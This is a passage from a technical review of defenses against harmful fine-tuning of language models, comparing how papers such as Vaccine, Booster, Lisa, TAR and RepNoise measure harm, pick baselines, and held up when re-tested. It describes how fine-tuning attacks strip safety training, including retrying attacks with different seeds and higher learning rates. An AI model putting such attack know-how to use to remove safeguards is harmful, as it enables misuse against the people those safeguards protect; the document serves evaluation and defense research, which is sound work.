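| Word matching, answers without a refusal phrase | 30% | 60% | A |
| Moderation model, answers flagged | 30% | 20% | B |
| Graded judge, average score | 0.06 | 0.18 | A |

Defense A scores better on word matching because that method counts the nonsense as harmful, and better with the graded judge because the judge gives little weight to vague answers. Defense B scores better with the moderation model, which treats vague and detailed answers alike. Which result matters depends on the purpose. A company worried about its reputation may mind all 30 vague answers, but someone concerned about serious misuse should mind the 20 detailed ones more.

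*CTRAP* (2025), which introduced the defense of that name, used the BeaverTails moderation model twice, once with both the question and the answer and once with the answer alone. When the moderation model also sees a harmful question, it sometimes accepts only an explicit refusal as safe, which would penalize a defense that aims for nonsense. On Llama-2-7B, averaged over five mixtures of harmful and harmless data, Booster scored 3.1 and CTRAP 3.6 with the question included. With the answer alone, the order reversed, with Booster at 1.9 and CTRAP at 1.7, but these gaps are too small to show that either defense is better. The undefended model's score changed more, falling from 22.7 to 16.8 when the judge no longer saw the question.

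A defense's measured effect also depends on the test questions. *Surgery* tests the same fine-tuned models on BeaverTails and two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and SorryBench. ConstrainedSFT, a defense that limits changes to the first few words of an answer, lowered the harmful score from 27.6 to 17.6 on BeaverTails but only from 30.9 to 28.4 on SorryBench. Surgery lowered it by 18 to 19 points on all three. Scores from different harm benchmarks correlate only partly.

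### Three meanings of utility

Papers in the Vaccine and Booster line usually measure utility as accuracy on the user's own task. Paying customers care most about this, but the choice of task affects how much a defense appears to reduce utility. In *Targeted Vaccine*, T-Vaccine lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 95.0% to 92.4% on SST-2 and from 17.6% to 14.0% on GSM8K. The two losses are similar in percentage points, but the model lost a fifth of its correct answers on GSM8K and less than 3% of them on SST-2. Sentiment labeling is so easy for these models that even a fairly damaged one may do well on SST-2.

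General benchmarks measure whether a model has become worse at things the customer didn't train it for. Hossain and colleagues use 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, and check whether it can substitute for other benchmarks. When an attack lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. MMLU-Pro is therefore good enough for a rough check of general damage, but it misses some losses in particular skills.

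A defended model may also start to refuse harmless requests. A model that refuses everything gets a harmful score of zero, the best possible. Task accuracy sometimes reveals the problem indirectly. In *Booster*, the model with ordinary safety training reached 81.5% on SST-2 when the user's data were entirely harmless, but 93.1% when a tenth of the data were harmful. Huang and colleagues suspect that the safety training had taught the model to refuse harmless questions too, which would mean the harmful examples improved accuracy by helping it unlearn its refusals. With Booster, accuracy on entirely harmless data was 92.9%.

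*CTRAP* addresses the same concern, that the model would learn to refuse everything, by adding 5,000 ordinary conversations to the safety training. Like the paper by Huang and colleagues, it reports harmful scores and task accuracy but no separate rate of refusals to harmless requests, which would be easy to measure. Without that rate, a drop in accuracy could mean that the model has become less capable or that it is refusing questions it could answer.

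### Why a broken model can look safe

Most judges look only for harmful content, so a ruined model can get a low harmful score, as Vaccine's did with strong random noise. In one example from *CTRAP*, the attacked model responds to a request for offensive language with "There are no" followed by "error" over and over, and the moderation model labels this harmless. CTRAP is designed to produce this result, but a defense that ruined the model by accident would get an equally low harmful score.

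Task accuracy can separate the two cases only if researchers measure it after the same attack as the harmful score. The main tables in *CTRAP* give harmful scores after training on harmful or mixed data, but accuracy only after training on harmless data. They therefore don't show whether a customer who accidentally uploads data that is 5% harmful would still get a working sentiment classifier.

*Surgery* reports harmful score and accuracy at three learning rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on GSM8K with 10% harmful data. SPARD, another defense that acts during the user's training, is included for comparison. Each cell shows harmful score / accuracy.

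| Learning rate | No defense | SPARD | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 14.8 / 47.7 | 12.3 / 67.4 | 1.5 / 19.4 |
| 0.000005 (default) | 27.6 / 64.7 | 20.6 / 68.2 | 8.9 / 68.5 |
| 0.00005 | 43.2 / 8.7 | 41.4 / 28.0 | 23.3 / 6.2 |

Surgery gets its lowest harmful score, 1.5, at the lowest rate, but at that rate the model solves fewer than one in five problems. The low rate can't be the only reason, because the undefended model solves 47.7% at the same rate and the model defended with SPARD solves 67.4%. At the default rate, Surgery is safer than both and about as accurate as SPARD, so that result is much better evidence for the method.

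A damaged model doesn't always look safe. The undefended model had the highest rate, giving flagged answers to 43.2% of harmful prompts, even though it could solve only 8.7% of the problems. Hossain and colleagues found that some of their attacks produced models that complied readily but had lost so much ability that their answers might be of little practical use, so they count an attack only if it lowers the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value.

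A defense that removes hazardous knowledge is meant to lower a model's accuracy on WMDP's four-option questions to about 25%, but a broken model that picks options at random gets the same score. A low WMDP score is therefore weak evidence that the defense worked unless the model still does well on general questions.

### How far the Vaccine and Booster line is consistent

The most consistent group of papers consists of *Vaccine*, *Booster* and four that descend from them: *Targeted Vaccine*, *CTRAP*, *Pharmacist* and *Surgery*. All six take their harmful examples from BeaverTails or the set derived from it, use the BeaverTails moderation model as judge, and mix harmful examples into SST-2 or GSM8K at several ratios. Five use p = 0.1 as the default, while *CTRAP* tests five ratios from 0.05 to 0.25 and also purely harmful data. The setups overlap partly because Tiansheng Huang, the first author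 of *Vaccine* and *Booster*, is also an author of *CTRAP* and *Surgery*.

If this shared protocol made the papers' numbers comparable, the same undefended model should score about the same in each paper. The table gives the harmful score of that model, which has ordinary safety training but no special defense, at p = 0.1 unless otherwise noted below.

| Paper | Main model | Safety training | Score, SST-2 | Score, GSM8K |
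|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine* | Llama-2-7B | Safe answers from BeaverTails | 55.2 | 68.4 |
| *Booster* | Llama-2-7B | 5,000 answers from the derived set | 33.7 | 14.8 |
| *Targeted Vaccine* | Llama-2-7B | 2,000 answers from the derived set | 30.9 | 69.7 |
| *Pharmacist* | Llama-2-7B | 11,604 answers from BeaverTails | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| *CTRAP* | Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 answers from the derived set, 5,000 conversations | 9.4 | – |
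| *Surgery* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | By the developer | 34.2 | 27.6 |

The scores vary widely, even among the four papers that use Llama-2-7B. The *Vaccine* figure for GSM8K comes from uploads of 5,000 examples, probably at p = 0.05, so it can't be fairly compared with the others. *Booster* and *Targeted Vaccine* differ by less than three points on SST-2 but by 55 on GSM8K. Their safety training differs in the number of examples, the learning rate and the size of the LoRA matrices, and it isn't clear which of these, if any, is responsible for the GSM8K gap. Gemma-2-9B scores 9.4 in *CTRAP* and 64.3 in *Booster*, where the user uploads twice as many examples and the safety training includes no ordinary conversations.

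The papers' training settings also differ. *Surgery* updates every weight and makes five passes over the user's data, while the others train LoRA adapters, usually for 20 passes. *Pharmacist* says the user's fine-tuning uses the same settings as the safety training. Taken literally, that means a learning rate 50 times as high as in *Booster*.

These differences can change which defense seems better. In their own papers, Booster scores 6.4 on GSM8K and T-Vaccine scores 18.0, so Booster seems safer by final score. T-Vaccine seems better by the share of the undefended score removed, because it reduced a score of 69.7 by 74%, while Booster reduced a score of 14.8 by 57%. Neither comparison settles which defense is better, because the same percentage reduction may be easier or harder to achieve from a high starting score.

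*Pharmacist* compares Booster, T-Vaccine and the original Vaccine in one experiment, on GSM8K with the full set of safe answers from BeaverTails. The undefended model scores 62.5, Booster 61.4, T-Vaccine 54.6 and Vaccine 52.0. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between Booster and no defense is well within sampling error, even before counting variation between training runs. The experiment shows that Booster's advantage depends on the safety data, which the shared protocol doesn't specify. It doesn't refute the results in *Booster*, because the undefended model in *Pharmacist* scores 57.5 even after harmless fine-tuning, and a method designed to preserve refusals can't do much for a model that refuses so rarely.

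Comparisons within one table are safer because every method uses the same model, data and judge, but the figures still need checking. In *CTRAP*, the averages for Booster and RepNoise on purely harmful data with Gemma-2-9B are swapped between two tables. In another table, the rows for Vaccine and for NPO, a method for unlearning harmful behavior, are identical, which suggests a copying error.

A reader comparing defenses from different papers in this line of work can first check whether the undefended models score alike. That check is often impossible with papers outside it, because they measure harm differently. TAR reports 35.2% accuracy on hazardous biology questions, Qi and colleagues report the share of answers given the worst grade, and Surgery reports a harmful score of 8.9. These are all percentages, but no formula converts one into another. Comparing such defenses requires running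 them again under the same conditions.

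## Which baselines the papers compare against

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, so readers depend on the comparisons within each paper, and the choice of baselines limits what those can show. Several papers compare a new defense with an undefended model and a few earlier defenses, but leave out easy remedies that a provider could try first.

### What each kind of baseline can show

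A comparison with an undefended model shows whether the defense has any effect under the test's settings. If the researchers choose a needlessly high learning rate, the undefended model refuses less often after fine-tuning, which makes any defense look better.

Comparing a new defense with earlier ones shows whether it is an improvement, provided that the earlier ones run with suitable settings. *Booster*, for example, reports a harmful score of 33.9 for RepNoise on Qwen2-7B, worse than the undefended model's 25.5. Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, had found it much safer than an undefended model in their own tests. RepNoise may be that fragile, or its settings may not have suited Qwen, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

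A provider can mix safety examples into the user's data, lower the learning rate or filter out harmful examples. Comparing a new defense with these simple remedies shows whether it is needed, since there is little reason to adopt it if one of them works as well.

### The baselines in six papers

The table below covers six papers from 2024 to 2026. Four belong to the Vaccine and Booster line, where the same defenses reappear. Of the other two, *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) adapts older methods from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the damage comes from poor choices of ordinary training settings.

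The table covers only six papers, while the survey alone lists 38 defenses. The last two are included because they test simple remedies, so the table probably makes such tests look more common than they are. All six papers also include an undefended model as a baseline.

| Paper | When its defense acts | Other baselines | Do they act at the same stage? | Simple remedy among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
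| *Vaccine* | During safety training | EWC, VLGuard, KL penalty | No | Yes, safety examples (VLGuard) |
| *Booster* | During safety training | Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa | All but Lisa | No |
| *Targeted Vaccine* | During safety training | Vaccine, RepNoise, TAR | Yes | No |
| *Surgery* | During the user's fine-tuning | Lisa, SafeGrad, ConstrainedSFT, AsFT, SPARD, DSS | Yes | No |
| *Unforgotten Safety* | Mostly during the user's fine-tuning | SafeInstr, Lisa, Safe LoRA | All but Safe LoRA | Yes, safety examples (SafeInstr) |
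| *Rethinking Safety* | During the user's fine-tuning | Better training settings, safety examples, A-GEM, three standard ways to limit weight changes | Yes | Yes, several |

None of the six papers uses a data filter as a baseline. Only Kim and colleagues searched for better settings for the undefended model and used the result as a baseline.

In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues tested their own method at six strengths but each of the three other methods at only one fixed setting. A single setting is weak evidence of how a method like EWC performs. When they combined EWC with Vaccine, accuracy on SST-2 was 93.6% at the weakest of three EWC settings and 54.4% at the strongest.

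*Surgery* describes how the six earlier defenses work but doesn't give their settings. It does vary the learning rate, which changes the ranking. At the default rate, Surgery has a harmful score of 8.9 and an accuracy of 68.5%, better than the 16.1 and 68.2% of AsFT, which penalizes weight changes outside a direction thought to be safe. At ten times that rate, AsFT is better on both measures, with 19.3 and 71.7% against Surgery's 23.3 and 6.2%. AsFT might have done better in the main comparison at a learning rate chosen to suit it.

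### Lisa as a baseline in three papers

Three of these papers use Lisa as a baseline. Lisa alternates between training on safety examples and training on the user's data, and penalizes large weight changes in both phases. The table shows harmful scores without a defense and with Lisa, all at p = 0.1.

| Paper | Model | SST-2, undefended → Lisa | GSM8K, undefended → Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Booster* | Llama-2-7B | 33.7 → 23.7 | 14.8 → 5.1 |
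| *Surgery* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.2 → 18.7 | 27.6 → 14.8 |
| *Unforgotten Safety* | Llama-2-7B | 78.3 → 6.6 | 76.7 → 1.8 |

On SST-2, Lisa lowers the score from its undefended level by 30% in *Booster*, 45% in *Surgery* and 92% in *Unforgotten Safety*. It is a middling defense in the first two papers, where the new method mostly beats it, and one of the best in the third.

The setups differ in several ways that could explain this. *Unforgotten Safety* used 5,000 user examples, 500 of them harmful, and a learning rate five times as high as in *Booster*, which probably helps explain why its undefended model did so badly. Its safety training used 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half harmful requests with detailed refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. Lisa then received 250 safety examples during the user's fine-tuning. In *Surgery*, Meta had done the safety training,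 so Lisa couldn't rehearse the data that had taught the model to refuse. *Unforgotten Safety* also used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, while the other two papers used the BeaverTails moderation model.

Lisa scored well in *Unforgotten Safety*, but it also made models refuse more harmless requests, an effect the other two papers don't measure. After fine-tuning on data that were 10% harmful, the models trained with Lisa refused between 8.5% and 23.5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, while the undefended models refused about 1%.

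Lisa's results on Gemma models vary even more, and either of the following results alone would give the wrong idea of how reliable it is. In *Booster*, Lisa reduced the harmful score of Gemma-2-9B from 64.3 to 30.8 on SST-2. In *Surgery*, Lisa raised the score of the instruction-tuned version from 27.3 to 32.2 on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by two points.

Vaccine's scores vary widely between papers, but its advantage over the undefended model is similar. With SST-2, p = 0.1 and 1,000 user examples, it scores 48.2 in its own paper, 28.3 in *Booster* and 23.8 in *Targeted Vaccine*, which is 7.0, 5.4 and 7.1 points better than the undefended model. Most of the difference in Vaccine's scores therefore comes from the undefended model, which had different safety data in the two later papers. The attack in *Booster* also made only 2,000 updates, half as many as in *Vaccine*.

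Vaccine's lead over the undefended model varies too much to predict the result of a new test. Within *Booster*, it was 9.1 points when the user uploaded 500 examples and 1.5 points when the user uploaded 2,500.

### Safety examples and continual-learning methods

Alssum and colleagues treat safety as the first task a model learns and the user's task as the second. They tried six continual-learning methods on harmless data, then tested three of them with 10% harmful data:

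- DER (dark experience replay) stores some safety examples together with the raw output scores that the safety-trained model gave for them. During the user's fine-tuning, it penalizes the model for giving different scores.
- A-GEM compares the update that the user's data call for with the one that stored safety examples call for. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the user's update.
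- LwF (learning without forgetting) stores no safety examples. It keeps the model's last hidden states on the user's data close to those of the safety-trained model.

With f(x) as the model's current scores for a stored request x, and z as the stored scores, DER minimizes:

loss on the user's data + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

λ sets how strongly the model must hold on to its old answers. The table compares these methods with three existing defenses on Llama-2-7B. SafeInstr, which mixes in safety examples, is the simple remedy. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, then performance on the user's task.

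| Method | GSM8K | SST-2 | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.7 / 22.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 / 21.4 | 6.4 / 94.7 | 7.2 / 19.5 |
| Lisa | 1.8 / 20.0 | 6.6 / 95.1 | 1.2 / 17.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4 / 23.0 | 72.4 / 94.7 | 35.5 / 18.3 |
| DER | 2.3 / 20.8 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 1.7 / 19.5 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 / 20.6 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 6.8 / 17.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.3 |

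Alssum and colleagues recommend DER, but the result for SafeInstr seems at least as important. On each task, SafeInstr, which mixes in safety examples, achieved between 94% and 99% of DER's reduction in harmful answers, with task performance at least as good. A provider may still want the further reduction, since SafeInstr's 7.2% rate of harmful answers is about four times DER's 1.7%. But a new defense shown only to beat the undefended model in this experiment could easily be worse than SafeInstr.

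Alssum and colleagues then dropped SafeInstr from their further tests, so we don't know how it would do with more harmful data. At p = 0.3 on GSM8K, models trained with DER complied with 4.8% of harmful requests, and those trained with Lisa with 7.1%. Both methods also worked with only 50 safety examples, or 1% of the size of the user's dataset. In that setting, the compliance rates at p = 0.1 were 3.5% for DER and 3.1% for Lisa.

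The LwF results need checking because the rates of harmful answers on the three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%) are the same in the tables for harmful and harmless data. Performance on two of the tasks is also identical. This could be a copying error. Alssum and colleagues report that LwF's harmful answers jump to 55.6% at p = 0.2, but if there is an error, LwF may start to fail at a lower harmful ratio than this suggests.

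Comparing a defense only with EWC, the continual-learning baseline in *Vaccine*, can make continual-learning methods in general look weak. In tests on harmless data, the undefended model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K alone. EWC reduced this only to 44.8%, while DER and A-GEM reduced it to less than 1%.

Mixing in safety examples also looked weak in *Vaccine*. Following VLGuard, *Vaccine* added 500 safety examples to the user's 1,000 examples, and the harmful score at p = 0.1 fell only from 55.2 to 54.4. The original safety data may be the reason, because the Vaccine model apparently scored 43.8 before the user's fine-tuning began. Repeating safety examples can't do much if they didn't make the model safe the first time.

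The table in *Vaccine* makes VLGuard look even worse by giving its average harmful score as 60.2, when its five scores average 52.3. The correct average is slightly better than the 53.2 for ordinary safety training, but the printed one is much worse. At p = 0.2, VLGuard's score of 53.6 is about level with Vaccine's 56.6, given the sampling error.

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves that mixing in safety examples reduces how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning, even when they are a substitute for the original safety data. But *Beyond Average Safety* points out that adding a safety loss to the training controls only the average over the safety examples. A model could keep a good average while it stops refusing requests in one small but serious category, and the averages in the table above wouldn't reveal this.

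### Ordinary training settings

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training choices cause much of the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, two datasets of ordinary instructions, and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each update. They also tried more passes over the data to make up for slower learning.

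The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, judged by word matching, and then a score from 1 to 10 for following instructions.

| Training | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 16.0 / 4.46 | 18.5 / 4.98 |
| Best settings found | 4.6 / 4.89 | 8.1 / 4.67 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 4.8 / 4.30 | 9.8 / 4.97 |
| A-GEM | 0.6 / 3.81 | 2.3 / 4.16 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7 / 4.33 | 3.1 / 5.38 |

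On these data, better training settings improved safety about as much as safety examples did. With the Dolly data, the model also became better at following instructions, so it wasn't safer because it had learned less. A defense tested only against the ordinary settings could get credit for an improvement that better settings alone would have produced.

On WildJailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, the best settings for Dolly lowered the share of unsafe responses only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The model's score on harmless prompts from the same collection fell from 80.5 to 74.8. Kim and colleagues also consider the search for good settings resource-intensive, and a provider might have to repeat it for different kinds of customer data.

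Their own defense, weight averaging, is meant to avoid that search. After each update, it calculates a running average of the weights:

average(t) = η · average(t − 1) + (1 − η) · weights(t)

The paper attributes the method's success to the influence of the original weights, which this average is supposed to preserve. But the best reported result uses η = 0.25, which leaves the original weights making up less than a millionth of the average after ten updates. The method may work, but the printed formula doesn't explain why.

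Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always require a remedy. When Kim and colleagues used 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, the model gave no unsafe answers by the same measure. They didn't test explicitly harmful training data, so we can't conclude from their results that better settings would stop someone who uploads such data.

*Surgery* provides a little evidence on that case. At a tenth of the default learning rate, the undefended model had a harmful score of 14.8, the same as Lisa's at the default rate, but its accuracy was only 47.7%, compared with Lisa's 69.5%. This is a harsh test of lowering the learning rate because *Surgery* kept the number of passes at five. More passes, which Kim and colleagues allowed at lower rates, might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

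*Antidote* reports that a high learning rate or many passes over the user's data can easily defeat earlier defenses. A provider that keeps both low may therefore already have a simple safeguard, whichever defense it adds.

### Filtering and random noise

In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues argue that no filter can remove all harmful data. *Booster* and *Surgery* make the stronger assumption that harmful and harmless examples cannot be separated. Yet where Vaccine's advantage shrinks, at higher proportions of harmful data, Huang and colleagues say that such uploads are less common because they are "more easily identified by conventional screening". If a provider screens uploads anyway, the baselines should include screening combined with ordinary training.

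The published figures allow a rough estimate of how that baseline would do. At the error rates in Huang and colleagues' survey, the BeaverTails moderation model would cut the harmful ratio of an upload from 10% to just under 1%. In *Vaccine*, the model with ordinary safety training scored 49.8 at p = 0.01. Vaccine scored 48.2 at p = 0.1 with no filter, a difference well within the sampling error. The filter alone might therefore have done about as well as Vaccine. Using both might have been better, since Vaccine scored 42.2 at p = 0.01.

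In *Booster*, the undefended model scored 1.3 with harmless data and 21.9 at p = 0.05. If the score rises linearly between these points, it would be about 5 after filtering, compared with Booster's 8.3 at p = 0.1. These estimates favor the filter because the harmful data are undisguised and come from the same collection as the moderation model. They also depend on the missed examples being as damaging as the rest. But the main experiments in both papers also use undisguised BeaverTails data, so a filter would be a fair baseline there.

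Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Panacea* that adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights could undo harmful behavior, though the model got worse at the user's task. They call this solution "embarrassingly simple" and designed their method, Panacea, to avoid the loss in performance.

Kim and colleagues found almost the opposite when they added noise to a model that was still safe. Its refusals disappeared before its general ability did. Both results could be right if noise mainly disrupts whatever the model learned most recently, which would be harmful behavior in the first case and refusals in the second. Noise would then be a useful baseline for methods that repair a model, but it would be a bad idea to add it to a model that still has its safeguards.

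### Do defenses at different stages need to be compared?

Researchers can reply that defenses at different stages solve different problems. The publisher of an open-weight model can't use Lisa or SafeInstr, so a comparison with them wouldn't help the publisher choose a defense. Defenses at different stages can also complement each other, so a new one might be worth having even if it doesn't outperform the others.

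This reply is convincing for open-weight defenses but much weaker for *Vaccine*, *Booster* and *Surgery*, which all assume a fine-tuning service whose provider can choose a defense at any stage. Even defenses applied at the same stage can have different purposes. T-Vaccine, TAR and RepNoise all change the safety training, but TAR and RepNoise are meant to withstand attackers who have the weights.

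*Booster* shows why comparing defenses across stages can be useful. Averaged over four user tasks, Booster's harmful score is 14.6, far below Vaccine's 25.2 and RepNoise's 28.1 but close to the 15.0 of Lisa, which acts at a different stage. On AlpacaEval, a task with open-ended questions, Lisa scores 14.3 and Booster 36.7. Booster is more accurate on the user tasks, averaging 60.7% against Lisa's 57.2%.

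Huang and colleagues also argue that alignment-stage methods use fewer computing resources, because a provider applies them only once. In their measurements, Booster lengthened the safety training from 0.54 to 1.86 hours. Lisa and ordinary fine-tuning both took about 0.10 hours per request, but Lisa needed about 5 GB more memory. In *Surgery*, which used full fine-tuning (updating every weight), Lisa increased the time from 0.19 to 0.42 hours and memory use by 51 GB. The argument is therefore stronger for providers that use full fine-tuning than for those that use LoRA.

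Researchers should test defenses together if they are supposed to complement each other. *Vaccine* (Huang et al.) tests its method in combination with EWC. On SST-2, adding EWC at a medium setting lowered the harmful score from 48.2 to 44.6 and accuracy from 93.8% to 92.2%. On GSM8K, the same setting didn't lower the harmful score, which was 70.0 compared with 69.4 for Vaccine alone.

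## What happened when published tests were repeated

Most of the results so far come from the teams that developed the defenses, and many rest on one training run per setting. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests of two defenses, RepNoise and TAR. They found both much easier to break than the original papers suggested. (Xiangyu Qi is also the first author of the 2023 paper on fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

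### The re-test of RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR because the original papers define the attacker clearly and state when the defense fails. RepNoise pushes a model's activations for harmful text toward random noise, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks. The researchers downloaded the models that the developers had released rather than rebuild the defenses, which could have introduced errors. The RepNoise model was a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the TAR model was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which hazardous biology knowledge was supposed to have been removed.

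They also kept to each paper's threat model, in which the attacker has the weights but can only fine-tune them, so other changes, such as deleting weights, don't count. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which fix the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples.

Rosati and colleagues reported that the RepNoise model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code did not shuffle the data, and the model always gave its most likely answer, so every repetition of the test produced the same score. Qi, Wei and colleagues reproduced the published results without shuffling, then turned shuffling on and changed nothing else. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five attacked models scored almost the same as an attacked model with no defense.

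The re-test of TAR repeated three 1,000-step attacks from the original paper. Before any attack, the TAR model answers about 25% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, no better than guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues originally reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of five runs for each attack exceeded 60%, which is close to the undefended model's accuracy.

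In both cases, the published figures fell within the range of the five new runs. The developers had therefore reported real results, but results varied widely between runs, and other runs made the defense look much worse.

Small changes in software and settings also made attacks more successful. When Qi, Wei and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library, the attacks on both defenses became more reliable, and the RepNoise model ended up as harmful as the undefended one. The library may not explain the whole effect, because the two programs also differed slightly in how they calculated the loss. For TAR, a slight change in the training settings made an attack that had sometimes failed work consistently.

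The researchers also looked into why TAR stops some attacks. They found that the first few training steps on the TAR model produce extremely large gradients, and they suspect that the resulting updates damage the model. When training stayed stable from the start, most of the hazardous knowledge came back in every run.

In the final version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge a pattern that fits this explanation. When the attacked model still does badly on hazardous questions, it also does badly on the general questions it was supposed to keep answering. They consider this acceptable because an attacker who wants a useful model has to preserve its abilities. That is reasonable for a publisher of open weights, but it means that TAR protects much less against an attacker who avoids damaging the model's general abilities.

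Neither defense seems to have removed the harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples made the RepNoise model answer many harmful questions again. Qi, Wei and colleagues used examples that earlier studies had found especially likely to weaken refusals, so an ordinary customer's data might have a smaller effect. The TAR model regained much of its hazardous biology knowledge after training on harmless texts that the defender had used to preserve the model's other knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had found almost no recovery after training on economics texts, but they used one-tenth the learning rate. The two results may differ because of the texts, the learning rate or both.

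### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that one run of an attack succeeds with probability q and that the runs are independent. All k runs fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.3 and k = 5, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A defense that stops this attack 70% of the time will probably fail against someone who tries five times. The table gives this probability for three values of q.

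| Success rate of one run | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that the attacker can recognize a success. An attacker who has the weights can do so by asking each attacked model a few harmful questions and keeping the most harmful model. In a fine-tuning service, every attempt requires another upload, which the provider can inspect, charge for and use as grounds to close the account. For customers who upload harmful examples by accident, the success rate of a single run matters more than the worst result of five.

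A defense that fails against repeated attempts can still make attacks more expensive. If each run succeeds with probability q, an attacker needs 1/q runs on average for one success. At $20 per run and a 30% success rate, a success costs about $67 on average. Qi, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such defenses may raise an attacker's costs, but set out to test whether the defenses prevent the worst case.

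The same formula shows that a few failed runs prove little. If an attack's true success rate were 45%, five runs would still all fail about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, five failures therefore rule out only success rates above roughly 45%, and three failures rule out only those above 63%. To rule out a success rate above 10%, a tester would need 29 failures in a row. Few research groups have the resources to run every attack that many times, so it makes sense to spend repeated runs on the attacks that came closest to working.

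### Side effects that the first tests missed

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR reduced general ability by about ten points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Qi, Wei and colleagues found the same loss on MMLU but much larger losses on other tests. The table shows the scores before any attack. Version 1 is the TAR model that the developers first released, and version 2 is a corrected one.

| Test | No defense | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
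|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests, lower is better) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests, lower is better) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

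On GSM8K, the score fell from 74.4 to under 5 with either version. The researchers found that the TAR models often wrote nonsense on these tests. MMLU probably misses much of this, because a model can do well on it by preferring the right letter, without writing a sentence. The researchers note that *Booster* also reported this collapse in the TAR model.

The last two rows show that, even without an attack, the TAR models complied with more ordinary harmful requests than the undefended model did. This version of TAR was meant to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, not to preserve refusals, and the extra training seems to have weakened them.

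The biology score depended on how the testers asked the questions. Version 1 scored about 25% in the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read its full answers, it scored above 45% without fine-tuning. An attacker could therefore have obtained part of the "removed" knowledge by asking the model questions.

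Version 2 closed this gap, but it did much worse on harmless biology questions. The researchers asked both versions 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of the answers. Higher perplexity usually means less fluent text. The undefended model scored 3.8, version 1 scored 5.0 and version 2 scored 16.4.

### How the developers and others responded

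Qi, Wei and colleagues checked their versions of the methods with the two teams that developed the defenses. They used version 2 of the TAR model for most of their re-test experiments because its developers asked them to.

Tamirisa and colleagues answered in an appendix to the final version of their paper. They had found two mistakes. One was that the harmless data they used to preserve the model's abilities contained a lot of the biology they wanted to remove. After cleaning the data and retraining with the same settings, they got version 2.

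The second mistake explains why their first tests had shown so little variation. Their distributed training software used a default seed instead of the seeds they set, so the attacks in their tests presented the data in orders that the model had already seen during its defensive training. Keeping the defender's and the attacker's examples separate would not have prevented this kind of overlap.

With the seeds corrected, they confirmed that TAR's resistance varies at 1,000 steps, but they maintain that it holds for 500 steps in nearly all of their attacks, whatever the order of the data. This is consistent with the re-test, where the attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, but it is narrower than the original claim. According to the 2025 conference version of the re-test, the TAR paper originally claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. The final version of the TAR paper claims "hundreds of steps".

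The two teams also disagree about how to summarize the results of many attacks. The original TAR paper averaged results from 28 attacks on the biology model. Qi, Wei and colleagues point out that 20 used the same dataset and the same basic approach with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which both teams found could defeat TAR. The average therefore gave little weight to the attack that worked best, which is the one an attacker would choose.

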